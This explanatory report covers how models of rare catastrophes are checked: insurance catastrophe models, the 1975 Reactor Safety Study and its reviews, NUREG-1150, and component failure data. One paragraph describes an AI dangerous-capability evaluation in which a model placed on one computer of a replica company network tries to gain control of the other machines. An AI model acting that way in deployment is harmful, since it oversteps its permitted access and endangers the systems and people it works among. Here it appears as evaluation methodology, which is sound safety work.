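# Validating models of rare catastrophes in terrorism insurance, nuclear risk and seismic hazard

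## How catastrophe models work and why few events can test them

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible disasters and estimates how often losses of each size will occur. Insurers use these models to set premiums, to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy, and to check whether they could pay all their claims after a very bad year. Nuclear regulators use a related method, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates an accident's probability by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to it. Seismologists use probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) to calculate how often the shaking at a site will exceed each strength. All three methods estimate the chances of events that have seldom or never happened, so nobody can check the estimates just by waiting and counting.

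Before 1992 insurers estimated catastrophe losses from past claims. When Hurricane Andrew hit South Florida that year, catastrophe modellers projected that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Insurers who worked from historical data did not believe the projection, but the final cost came to $15.5 billion. These figures come from a primer for regulators attached to the *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary, Aug. 13, 2025, Minutes* (2025) of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate.

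Past claims mislead partly because there are so few of them. *Catastrophe Models Property*, a reference page from the regulators at the NAIC, explains that even a 20-year average may not represent the true risk. Claims also go out of date as building codes, materials and an insurer's mix of properties change. The average can be too low or too high, and one taken just after a large hurricane may well be too high.

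### From a simulated event to an insured loss

Most catastrophe models have the same four parts. The first, the hazard module, contains an event catalogue, which is a database of simulated events, each with a strength, a location, a path and a yearly rate of occurrence. Modellers start from the historical record but must go beyond it, because the catalogue has to represent the full range of possible events (Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and Wylie, 2026, *Model Risk in Physical Risk Models*). Each event also has a footprint, which gives the wind speed, water depth or ground shaking at every place the event reaches.

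The vulnerability module then converts intensity into damage using damage functions, which are equations that give the expected damage to a building at each level of intensity. These functions vary with features such as the building's construction, age and height. The exposure module lists the insurer's properties, with their addresses, values and policy terms. Finally, the financial module applies deductibles, limits and reinsurance to calculate the insured loss.

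Suppose a simulated hurricane brings 130 mph gusts to a wooden house with an insured value of $400,000. If the damage function gives 20% damage at that speed, the loss is $80,000, and the insurer pays $70,000 after a $10,000 deductible. The program repeats the calculation for every property in the footprint, adds up the payments and moves on to the next event.

Little in this chain is specific to weather. NAIC lists terrorism and cyber incidents among the perils that firms now model. In a terrorism model, the event might be a truck bomb at a particular address, and the footprint would be the blast pressure on the buildings around it. PSHA covers only the first half of the chain, up to the shaking. PRA gets its probabilities from failures inside the plant instead, but it also produces a yearly rate for a very rare event.

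### Exceedance probability, return period and average annual loss

To see how often losses of each size occur, modellers draw events from the catalogue year by year. Some simulated years contain no event and others several. Verisk (2020), a firm that sells catastrophe models, describes recording either the largest single event loss in each year or the total of all that year's losses. The modeller then sorts the yearly figures from largest to smallest. With 10,000 simulated years, the 100th figure is the loss that a year has a 1% chance of reaching. Doing this for every level of loss gives the exceedance probability curve, which shows the yearly chance of exceeding each level of loss or shaking.

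The return period is the average time between events of at least a given size, or the inverse of their yearly rate. NAIC defines it as the inverse of the yearly exceedance probability, which is almost the same number for rare events. A loss with a 1% yearly chance has a return period of 100 years, but such losses do not occur at regular intervals. The chance of a century without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The average annual loss is the total loss across all simulated years divided by the number of years.

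An invented portfolio that only three events can damage shows how these measures fit together.

| Event | Yearly rate | Insured loss | Contribution to average annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate storm | 1 in 50 | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| Severe storm | 1 in 200 | $100 million | $0.5 million |
| Extreme storm | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $1.0 million |

The average annual loss is $1.7 million. Two of the storms cause losses above $50 million, and their combined annual rate is 6 in 1,000, so a loss of that size has a return period of about 167 years. The extreme storm accounts for more than half of the average annual loss, though it is probably the least understood. If its true rate were 1 in 500, the average annual loss would rise to $2.7 million. Fifty years of records would do little to distinguish the two rates, because the chance of seeing no extreme storm in that time is 95%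 at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one.

### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of checking

*Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2026) uses the standard distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that more knowledge would not remove, such as whether the extreme storm arrives next year or where next year's hurricanes will come ashore. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more knowledge would reduce, such as whether the extreme storm's rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 500, or how much damage a given wind does to a given roof.

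An exceedance probability curve shows the aleatory uncertainty. The epistemic uncertainty is doubt about whether the curve is right. More computing does not reduce that doubt, because a run of a million simulated years gives a smoother curve than a run of 10,000 but contains no new observations. The seven hurricane models that Heitfield compared all start from the same public database of storm tracks, which goes back to the 1850s. They still give different losses for the same ZIP codes, mainly because their developers made different assumptions and judgments. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues found that, for the average American house, two prominent modellers' estimates of average annual loss differ by about as much as the average estimate.

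Checking a model also involves both verification and validation. Verification means checking that the model's code and calculations do what its developers intended, while validation means checking that the model describes the real world well enough for its intended use. Verification should reveal that a program subtracts a deductible twice, but it won't reveal that a storm rate is wrong by a factor of two if the program processes that rate correctly.

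Florida's rules for hurricane models treat validation and verification as separate requirements. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) has one standard on replicating known hurricane losses, which is part of validation, and another on verifying the model's implementation.

A single disaster usually tests a model's damage estimates much more thoroughly than its frequency estimates. When the modellers came close to the cost of Hurricane Andrew, they showed that they could estimate the damage from a storm that had already made landfall. That was evidence about the damage functions and the property data, but it was almost no evidence of how often a storm like Andrew hits South Florida. An insurer needs to know the frequency just as much, because the premium depends on both frequency and damage.

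Hurricane models are the best public example of how this checking works. Florida's legislature created the commission in 1995, after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers, and insurers can use a model to support rates in the state only if the commission has approved it. Vendors must answer detailed questions about their methods and submit projected losses by ZIP code, and the commission publishes much of this material. Elsewhere, according to Heitfield, regulators may require insurers to disclose their use of models but do not typically certify or audit the models. Hurricanes are also frequent enough that modeled losses can be compared with actual claims. Terrorism and earthquake loss models have the same structure, so weaknesses that show up in hurricane models are worth looking for in those models too, although there is less evidence for finding them.

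### What a record without events can show

In the 1970s nuclear engineers faced the same problem with no events at all. Suppose an accident has the same probability p in every year, and that the years are independent of one another. The chance that one year passes quietly is 1 − p, and the chance that n years all do is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn),

where the approximation holds for small p. To find the largest p that a quiet record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%. Then pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

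p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true probability were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. This does not mean the true probability has a 95% chance of lying below the bound. That chance also depends on what else we know about the system, which a model is meant to supply.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, counted some 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. There had been no core melt, an accident in which the fuel overheats and melts. They wrote that this record gave "at best an upper bound" on the probability of a core melt. With 300 reactor-years, the bound is 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which they were reviewing, had estimated the probability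 at about 1 in 20,000.

The quiet record was consistent with that estimate, but it was consistent with much worse ones as well.

| True rate of core melts per reactor-year | Chance of none in 300 reactor-years | Chance of none in 60,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | practically zero |
| 1 in 20,000 | 98.5% | 5% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 99.9% | 74% |

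A reactor fleet twenty times more dangerous than the study estimated would still have had about a three-in-four chance of producing the record observed by 1978. Lowering the upper bound to 1 in 20,000 would take 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or 600 years for a fleet of 100 reactors, the number to which the study applied its results.

Even then, the test would be hard to pass. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect three core melts in 60,000 reactor-years, and the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. A record with no core melts over that period is likely only if the reactors are considerably safer than claimed.

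One way to lengthen the record is to count experience from similar systems. Lewis and colleagues mentioned some 2,000 reactor-years in the Navy but considered their applicability questionable. If all of them had been free of core melts and counted in full, the bound would fall to about 1 in 770, still some 26 times the study's figure. The pooled bound would also apply only to an average, which can look acceptable even when a few plants are dangerous. In 1975, for example, many commercial reactors lacked an automatic pump trip. In the study's calculations for one reactor, this trip cut the probability of a core melt after one type of failed shutdown by a factor of ten.

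The accident rate remains uncertain even after the first accident. One core melt in 300 reactor-years would be compatible with any rate from about 1 in 5,800 to about 1 in 63 per reactor-year, if we exclude only rates that give less than a 5% chance of one or more melts, or of one or fewer. Older experience also becomes less relevant as engineers modify plants, just as old storm losses do when building practices change.

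Frank von Hippel, a physicist and one of the seven members of the review group, wrote in a footnote of his own that he doubted anyone could apply the study's method well enough to give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below "the limit set by experience". The central difficulty for every model of this kind is that the historical record cannot test estimates below that limit, so confidence in them can be no greater than confidence in the calculations behind them.

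Tests of dangerous capabilities in AI systems raise a similar difficulty. An AI hazard proxy is a test whose result stands in for an AI system's contribution to a serious real-world harm that nobody has observed. For example, an evaluator might give a model access to one computer on a replica of a company's network and measure how often it gains control of the others. This is one stage of a cyberattack, and the evaluator may treat the result as evidence about a much larger harm, such as a month-long regional blackout. The proxy test is easy to repeat. If the model fails all of 300 independent attempts, the 3/n rule puts its success rate on that test below about 1%, but the rule gives no bound on the rate of blackouts.

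Because too few catastrophes have occurred to test the models directly, analysts have used independent review, data on component failures and near misses, ancient rocks that earthquakes have not toppled, simulated earthquakes, extrapolation from smaller attacks, comparison of rival models, and certification by regulators.

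## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, its review and its re-analysis

When the Reactor Safety Study appeared in October 1975, critics had no core melts to compare its estimate with, so they had to examine the calculation. An independent group spent a year doing this, and the nuclear industry responded to the group. By 1990 the regulator had a second analysis with better data.

The study (report number WASH-1400) followed two decades of failed attempts to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, describes how a statistician at General Electric proposed in 1953 to treat such a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and combine their probabilities. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic numbers. In the mid-1960s a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the US nuclear regulator, put the probability of a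 catastrophic accident between 10^-8 and 10^-16 per year. The AEC found these figures impossibly optimistic and traced much of the error to accidents in which one cause produces several failures.

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a new attempt. More than 50 people worked on it for three years. They analysed two plants in detail, a pressurized-water reactor at Surry in Virginia and a boiling-water reactor at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

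### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something that goes wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows what may happen next. At each branch, a safety system either works or fails. Multiplying the yearly rate of the starting event by the probabilities along a path gives the rate of that accident sequence. Adding the rates of all the sequences that end in a core melt gives the core melt rate.

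The branch probabilities often come from fault trees, in which the analyst starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling water, and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. Whole safety systems fail too rarely to leave useful statistics, so the analyst estimates their failure probabilities from records of more frequent failures in parts such as pumps and valves.

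Take an invented reactor in which a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Two identical pump trains stand ready to replace the lost water, and either one is enough. A train fails if its pump does not start (probability 0.008) or if its valve stays shut (0.002). These failures meet at an OR gate, where small probabilities roughly add, so each train fails about once in 100 demands. The core melts only if both trains fail, which is an AND gate. If the trains fail independently, the probabilities multiply:

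0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

A broken pipe followed by the loss of both trains then melts the core once in 10 million years.

Now suppose that one train failure in ten has a cause that disables both, for example because the same technician reassembled both pumps wrongly. This is a common-cause failure: one cause disables several components that the analyst had assumed would fail independently. The chance of losing both trains becomes

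0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011,

and the core melt rate rises elevenfold, to about 1 in 925,000 per year. Records of single trains would not reveal the difference, because each train still fails once in 100 demands.

Adding a third train doesn't help much either if the technician's mistake disables all three. The accident becomes only about 7% less likely, whereas it would become 100 times rarer if the trains failed independently.

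Rasmussen's team did this for many sequences and estimated 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an error band of a factor of 5 either way (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000). Taylor (1990) recorded in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees* that experts had previously expected a severe accident no more than about once in a million years of operation. The team found such accidents more likely than that, but much less deadly than earlier studies had suggested.

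### The Lewis Committee

In March 1977 Representative Morris Udall, who had held hearings on the study, complained that its presentation gave a misleading impression of certainty. He asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, offered a technical review instead. That July it chartered a group of seven under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

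The Lewis Committee, as it became known, had four tasks: to clarify the study's achievements and limits, assess outside experts' comments and the team's answers, examine the current state of risk assessment, and advise whether and how the NRC should use it in licensing. The NRC deliberately chose some past critics of the study, some defenders and some people who had stayed out of the dispute. One member worked for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organisation. Another, Robert Budnitz, became a senior NRC research official a month before the group reported. Because the group was so mixed, its agreed findings are more credible than the same findings would be from a panel of opponents.

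Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the core melt estimate was too high or too low, but they agreed that the error bounds on the study's accident probabilities were, in general, "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much. Some errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The study team had often chosen cautious values for uncertain quantities, as regulators do, and had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency. Other errors, such as missing accident sequences and poorly handled common causes, made reactors look safer than they were. Nobody could tell which kind of error outweighed the other, but every error of unknown size widened the true uncertainty.

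### Common causes, data and missing sequences

The harshest criticism concerned a calculation about control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core. The team needed the probability that three adjacent rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail. The figure for a single rod was 1 in 10,000. If rods fail independently, three fail together with a probability of 10^-12, and the team took this as its lower bound. For the upper bound, it assumed that whenever one rod fails there is a 1% chance that all of them do, which gives 10^-6. It then multiplied the two bounds and took the square root:

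√(10^-12 × 10^-6) = 10^-9.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the degree of arbitrariness in this "boggles the mind". They considered the lower bound absurdly low, yet it made the answer a thousand times smaller than the upper bound. An ordinary average of the two bounds would have been about 5 × 10^-7, which is 500 times higher than that answer, and nothing about the rods gave a reason to prefer one kind of average over the other.

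The study's estimate of shutdown failure could also be compared with operating experience. A test at a US-designed reactor in Germany had found the shutdown system inoperable. The NRC's staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign operation, and derived a probability of failure per demand four to five times the study's estimate. One event is weak evidence for an exact rate, but it did come from a real shutdown system.

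The team made a similar mistake when it analysed the March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which had disabled several supposedly independent safety systems. The last four working relief valves failed after five and a half hours, and the team wanted to know how likely they were to have failed sooner, when the reactor was losing coolant faster. It assumed that the valves had the same chance of failing at every moment and that their average life was the one failure time observed. Under those assumptions, the probability of an earlier failure is 1 − 1/e, or 63%, whatever the valves are like. In fact, the valves failed because the shared tank of compressed air that operated them had run out. Lewis and colleagues remarked that the same reasoning would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

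Much of the data was sparse. In some cases the team derived a whole probability distribution from a few observations, and often had to borrow failure rates from equipment outside the nuclear industry. The committee accepted this borrowing as the best option available, but the team should have carried the extra uncertainty through to the final result. The team also extended its findings from two reactors to 100 without widening the error band.

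To show that fault trees worked, the team had offered 50 comparisons in which observed and predicted failure rates agreed within a factor of 4. The comparisons were for simple devices such as meters and switches, where a single component with a known failure rate determines the answer. They tested the component data but not how the team combined failures or handled common causes, and the core melt estimate depended on both.

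One of the less serious statistical complaints was that the team fitted lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, to almost everything, including data that did not look lognormal at all. The committee thought this was unlikely to distort a result by more than a factor of two or three.

Completeness was harder to judge because a reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths from a first fault to a final outcome, and analysts can examine only a small share of them. Lewis and colleagues asked whether the omitted sequences could at least double the estimate. By 1978 nobody had found a new sequence with that large an effect. Some members of the group concluded that unknown sequences would multiply the core melt rate by a small factor at most, while others had a "nagging uncertainty" that an important one would still be found.

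Frank von Hippel attached a second dissenting footnote to the discussion of completeness. He questioned whether anyone could be so confident about the sum of many known and unknown sequences in a system as complex as a nuclear plant. Correcting the control rod calculation would not answer this objection, because better arithmetic on the known sequences does little to reduce uncertainty about the unknown ones.

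The team concluded that earthquakes added little to the risk, but that conclusion rested partly on an omission. The team had again used the square-root method, and had forgotten to count how many different pairs of safety systems an earthquake could disable. Other researchers, starting from different assumptions, had found that earthquakes might matter a good deal.

### Traceability, peer review and the summary

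The study was nearly a foot thick, and readers had to trace a calculation from the main report through one appendix after another. Lewis and colleagues considered this a major failing, because reviewers cannot find mistakes in a calculation they cannot reconstruct.

When the committee could reconstruct a calculation, it sometimes found mistakes. Critics had raised the danger of contaminated groundwater, and the study team had replied that radioactive strontium in a fairly small river would stay well below the permitted concentration. The committee repeated the calculation with the team's numbers and got a concentration ten times the limit.

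Reviewers had little time between the draft and the final version, and many of the people competent to review it worked for the reactor industry. The team also answered some sound criticism defensively or not at all. One company told the committee that it had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 remained in the final report. The commenters were also partly at fault, because the responsible comments were mixed with a great many that contained no analysis, some of which the committee thought did not deserve attention.

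Most people read only the executive summary, which compared reactor accidents with hurricanes, air travel and other familiar dangers. It counted early deaths but left out the cancers that would appear years later, and it put too little stress on how uncertain the probabilities were. The committee thought it did not really summarize the study, and that the NRC should have published any such comparison separately.

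Even so, Lewis and colleagues thought the method itself was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They valued the study most as a guide to which accidents mattered. The study had shown that small pipe breaks, human errors and transients (disturbances such as a sudden loss of electrical load) contributed a great deal to the risk, and they complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this.

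Such rankings are usually more reliable than absolute figures, because their order does not change if every sequence's estimated probability is too low by the same factor. But neglecting common causes of failure can change the order, because it lowers the estimates more for sequences in which several backup systems must fail than for the rest.

### The industry's reply

EPRI compared the committee's review with two of its own and found general agreement, except about failed reactor shutdowns and whether the study's results were conservative. EPRI estimated that the study could not have understated the risk by as much as a factor of 4. It found that, most likely, the mean estimate was 12 times too high and the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

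So the industry accepted the committee's main criticism, and even gave a large figure for it, but it disputed the claim that nobody could tell whether the estimate was high or low.

The three figures depend heavily on one another. The top of the study's error band is 25 times its bottom. If EPRI meant that this ratio should be 13 times larger, it becomes 325, or a factor of about 18 on either side of the centre. Around the original estimate of 1 in 20,000, the top of the wider band would be 1 in 1,100, far above EPRI's ceiling of 1 in 5,000. Also moving the centre down by a factor of 12, to 1 in 240,000, lowers the top to about 1 in 13,000, which is below the ceiling. On this reading, the top stays within the ceiling only if the study was too pessimistic by a factor of at least 4.5.

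The reassurance therefore depends on knowing how the cautious and optimistic errors balance, which the committee said it could not determine. A firm upper limit on the risk must also cover accident sequences that nobody has thought of. The accident record could not have settled the matter either, because 300 reactor-years without a serious accident were also compatible with much higher rates.

### The 1979 policy statement and Three Mile Island

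The NRC welcomed the study in 1975 with a press release in which it claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. On 18 January 1979, the commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary in a policy statement that their chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). They also no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable.

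In the statement, the commissioners supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment where the data were good enough. They allowed staff to compare the relative importance of accident sequences, but not to make the study's probabilities the main basis for a regulatory decision. Anyone quoting the study's overall results had to mention the wide uncertainty, and Hendrie enclosed instructions to send out future copies only with the Lewis report attached. Newspapers reported the statement as a rejection, and even the experts who reviewed the NRC's next big study remembered it that way.

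Ten weeks later, on 28 March, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open, coolant escaped, and the operators misread what was happening. The accident was a small loss of coolant made worse by human error. The presidential commission that investigated it pointed out that the accident was of the type that the study's analysis of a similar reactor had found most probable. According to Taylor, the accident reversed the NRC's policy, and the agency came to rely more and more on risk assessment.

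The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers but not its frequency estimate. At the estimated rate of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one is 1.5% in 300 reactor-years and about 3% in the broader count of 659. At the top of the study's error band, 1 in 4,000, the chances are 7% and 15%. A single accident cannot refute the estimate, and a partial melt may not be quite the event the team had in mind. But these probabilities are some evidence against the central figure, and they are consistent with the committee's view that the error band was too narrow.

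However, much less radioactive material escaped than one would expect from the study. The NRC therefore reassessed how much a damaged reactor would release, and that work grew into a new study of the whole risk.

### NUREG-1150 and its expert panels

The new study, NUREG-1150, covered Surry and Peach Bottom again and added Sequoyah, Grand Gulf and Zion. The first draft came out in February 1987. Three formal American reviews found defects in its methods, and the NRC had much of the work redone. The second draft followed in 1989. Herbert Kouts, who had served on the Lewis Committee, led the nine-member committee that reviewed it, and Rasmussen was also a member. Taylor, the NRC's executive director for operations, sent the committee's report to the commissioners in August 1990.

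The analysts used panels of experts for the most important questions that data and calculation could not settle. Specialists in elicitation first trained the experts to express their beliefs as probabilities. The panels then heard technical presentations, discussed the problem and had several weeks to study it or run their own calculations. Each expert gave a probability distribution in a private interview and documented the reasons for it. The analysts averaged the distributions, weighting every expert equally.

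To carry the uncertainty through to the risk estimates, a computer drew a value for each uncertain quantity from its distribution, calculated the risk, and repeated this many times with new values. It used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the values evenly across each distribution so that fewer runs can cover its full range. The result is a distribution of risk estimates, which is wider when experts disagree about, for example, how a containment building fails.

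This was a clear advance on the undocumented judgments of 1975, but the averaged results were still opinion. One question was whether molten fuel would burn through the steel containment shell at Peach Bottom. Accidents involving such a burn-through accounted for about 90% of the calculated deaths. According to Taylor, nearly every expert believed that the shell would either almost always fail or very rarely fail.

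Suppose that three of six experts give a probability of 0.95 and three give 0.05. The average is 0.5, which none of them believes. If one expert changes sides, the average becomes 0.65 or 0.35. When experts are split like this, the result depends on who sits on the panel, as the Kouts committee observed. One expert's choice of model had a similar effect on an earthquake hazard estimate that the study used.

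Some of the questions did not require expert opinion. For example, the experts split into two camps over how the seals of the main coolant pumps would fail, although engineers could have tested the seals. On another question, two of the three experts answered in words and only one supplied a probability distribution, and the reviewers could not see how the analysts had combined the three answers.

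The analysts treated human error less carefully than the physics. If the control rods fail to enter a boiling-water reactor, the operators have a few minutes to inject boron, which also stops the chain reaction. The Peach Bottom analysts put the chance that operators would fail to do this at 0.02. A separate team, using a different method, put it at 0.0001 for Grand Gulf, even though the operators there had to fetch keys first and the analysis assumed two people in the control room rather than the three assumed at Peach Bottom. The Kouts committee found no important difference between the control rooms that would explain this factor of 200, which is much larger than the error band on either plant's core damage estimate.

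The committee praised NUREG-1150 as a substantial step forward, especially in exposing uncertainty, but the committee could not repeat the analysis or check whether the results were complete and correct. It also listed omissions, including sabotage, accidents that begin while a reactor is shut down, the quality of plant management, and operators who misdiagnose a problem and take the wrong action.

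### What the two studies' agreement is worth

The Kouts committee compared the two studies for the plants that both covered, using medians and leaving out earthquakes and plant fires. By this time analysts used the term core damage frequency for the estimated yearly rate at which a reactor suffers serious fuel damage. The upper bounds in the table follow from the ratios Taylor gives between the median and the 95th percentile.

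| Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400, median | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 34,000 |
| NUREG-1150, median | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 530,000 |
| WASH-1400, 95th percentile | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 7,700 |
| NUREG-1150, 95th percentile | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 77,000 |

The medians differ by a factor of 2.6 for Surry, well within the 1975 study's error band, and by a factor of 15 for Peach Bottom. If the 1975 band for Peach Bottom was as wide below the median as above it, its lower end was about 1 in 155,000, and the later median falls below that.

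The older estimate may still have been right, because the plants had since changed. Surry's owner had connected the emergency water systems of its two reactors. Peach Bottom could now vent its containment and had better protection against a failed shutdown. Engineers had made some of these changes in response to kinds of accident that risk studies had identified. Data and methods had also improved. To separate the two effects, someone would have to apply the newer method to the plants as they were in 1975.

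Surry's closer agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the totals stayed close while the types of accident contributing to them changed. In the first study, loss-of-coolant accidents and leaks that bypass the containment made up 72% of the core damage frequency. In the second they made up 23%, and transients and power failures accounted for the rest. The analysts had added the failure of coolant pump seals as a cause of small leaks, which raised the estimated frequency of such leaks tenfold. Changes to the plant happened to offset the increase.

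Bartel reports that in 2015 Budnitz said the 1975 team had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". The first claim needs some qualification, because the study included small leaks but not pump seal failure, one of their main causes. Too few accidents have occurred to test the frequencies well, so the judgment that they were right has to rest largely on later studies of the same kind.

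The error bands are also hard to interpret. At Surry, the 95th percentile is 5.8 times the median in the first study and 5.6 times in the second. This similarity does not show that the Lewis Committee was wrong to call the first band too narrow, because the second band describes a modified plant and also leaves out whatever the analysts did not model.

Agreement between the studies makes a gross arithmetic error less likely, but it is much weaker evidence against errors that both would share. NUREG-1150 used the same kind of event trees and fault trees as WASH-1400, and its analysts took both data and fault trees from earlier risk studies. A West German study along the same lines as WASH-1400 had also reached comparable results, but it could have the same errors.

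Suppose there is a 20% chance that a study has omitted a kind of accident that makes the true core damage rate ten times its estimate. If a second study is certain to omit it too, its agreement with the first leaves that chance at 20%. If the second study had an even chance of discovering such an omission, and would otherwise agree with the first, its agreement lowers the chance to 11%.

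## Component failures and near misses as checks on reactor risk estimates

Core melts are too rare to test risk estimates directly, but pumps, valves and generators fail every year, and occasionally a reactor comes partway to an accident. Engineers use the component failures to check the numbers that go into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and the near misses to check the accident sequences it predicts. Both checks took time to develop. Bartel quotes Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, who doubted in the early years that adequate failure data existed.

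### Failure rates from plant records

US plants report equipment failures to a database run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. They also report how often each component started and how long it ran. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory review the entries and turn them into failure rates, which the NRC uses in its own risk models of US plants.

*Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) gives the latest rates, for 2006 to 2020. Emergency diesel generators, which power the safety systems when a plant loses the grid, failed to start 136 times in 61,363 attempts, or about once in 450. A diesel that starts has a 0.33% chance of failing in the first hour and about 0.12% in each later hour, so the total chance that it fails to start or to run for eight hours is about 1.4%. It is also out of service for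 tests and maintenance 1.5% of the time. Failures to start therefore make up less than a tenth of the chance that a diesel will not supply power for the full eight hours.

Similar machines can have very different failure rates. The extra generators that some plants keep for a total blackout failed to start 14 times in 625 attempts. Their average failure rate is 13 times that of the emergency diesels, so an analyst who used the diesel rate for them would greatly underestimate how often they fail.

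For rarer failures, the analysts have to rely on assumptions. No check valve failed to open in 44,791 attempts. The analysts follow a standard convention and count this as half a failure, which gives a rate of about 1 in 90,000. The 95% upper bound from the 3/n rule is 1 in 15,000. Large leaks are so rare that the analysts do not estimate their rates directly. For pumps, valves and tanks, they multiply the rate of small external leaks by 0.07, so the table's rates for large leaks are extrapolated, although they look like observations.

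Most of the recorded starts are tests. Ma and colleagues warn that failure rates from tests may not apply to some demands in a real emergency, such as a pump having to stop and restart. For relief valves, they now use only data from real demands.

### Updating a rate for one plant

A single plant has too few failures to give a reliable rate, so analysts start from the industry average and adjust it with the plant's own record by Bayes' rule. For failures to start, they describe the industry's experience with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. These act like a number of past failures and a number of past successes. If the plant then has f failures in n attempts, the updated average is

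(a + f) / (a + b + n).

For emergency diesels, Ma and colleagues give a = 23.8 and b = 10,700, an average of 0.22%. Suppose a plant with four diesels has 3 failures in 400 starts, which is nearly six years of starts at the industry's usual pace. The plant's own rate is 0.75%, more than three times the average. The update gives

(23.8 + 3) / (23.8 + 10,700 + 400) ≈ 0.24%.

The estimate has hardly changed. For a steam-driven pump with the same record, where a = 1.26 and b = 235, the estimate would rise from 0.53% to 0.67%, well over halfway to the plant's own rate.

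The difference comes from how much each component's reliability varies between plants. Diesels seem, from the records, to be about equally reliable across the industry, so the method attributes repeated failures at one plant mostly to chance. Steam-driven pumps vary more, so repeated failures are better evidence that a pump is unreliable. If the diesels at this plant were average, they would have had about a 6% chance of failing three or more times. The failures could be due to chance, but they could also be due to poor maintenance, and the updated figure would mask that. Ma and colleagues tell analysts to check that a plant's data are consistent with the industry's before combining them.

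Component failures are common enough to test whether pooling data across the industry improves estimates for individual plants. Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, estimated failure rates for five kinds of component from 1998–2000 data and compared them with the same plants' records for 2001–2015. The best pooling methods sometimes had about half the average error of estimates from each plant's data alone. For motor-driven pumps, however, the best pooling method gave worse estimates at 33 of 99 plants. Pooling can worsen estimates most at plants with unusually many failures, which are the plants a regulator most needs to find.

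### How far the rates have moved

*Failure Data Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) gives the study's assumptions. The table compares three of them with the latest averages.

| Failures per 1,000 attempts | Reactor Safety Study | 2006–2020 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diesel fails to start | 30 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Standby motor-driven pump fails to start | 1 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Motor-operated valve fails to open or close | 1 | 0.64 | 1.6 |

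The assumptions for pumps and valves have held up well. The new averages are lower, but within the factor of three that the study allowed in either direction. The diesel figure has fallen much further, although part of the drop may be because analysts now count failures in the first hour of running separately. With those included, the modern figure is 5.5 per 1,000, still less than a fifth of the old one.

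Plant equipment has probably improved too. The 2007 edition of the NRC's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* replaced inputs that dated from the 1970s to the early 1990s, and found that performance had since improved significantly in most cases. A model that still used the old inputs would have overstated failure rates.

PRAs could also underestimate risk as plants age, because most assume that a component's failure rate stays constant, while worn parts fail more often. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Bathtub Curve, Nuclear Safety, and Run-to-Failure*, the NRC examined component failures from 2007 to 2011 and found that more than 75% involved parts past their recommended service life. Regular updates capture the effects of wear only after parts fail, and a 15-year average responds slowly.

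### Scoring a near miss

The NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, following a recommendation by the Lewis Committee, because component data cannot show how failures combine. A precursor is a real event that completed part of the path to a catastrophe. Analysts enter what happened into the plant's risk model as fact, leave everything else at its usual probability, and calculate the chance that the event would have led to core damage.

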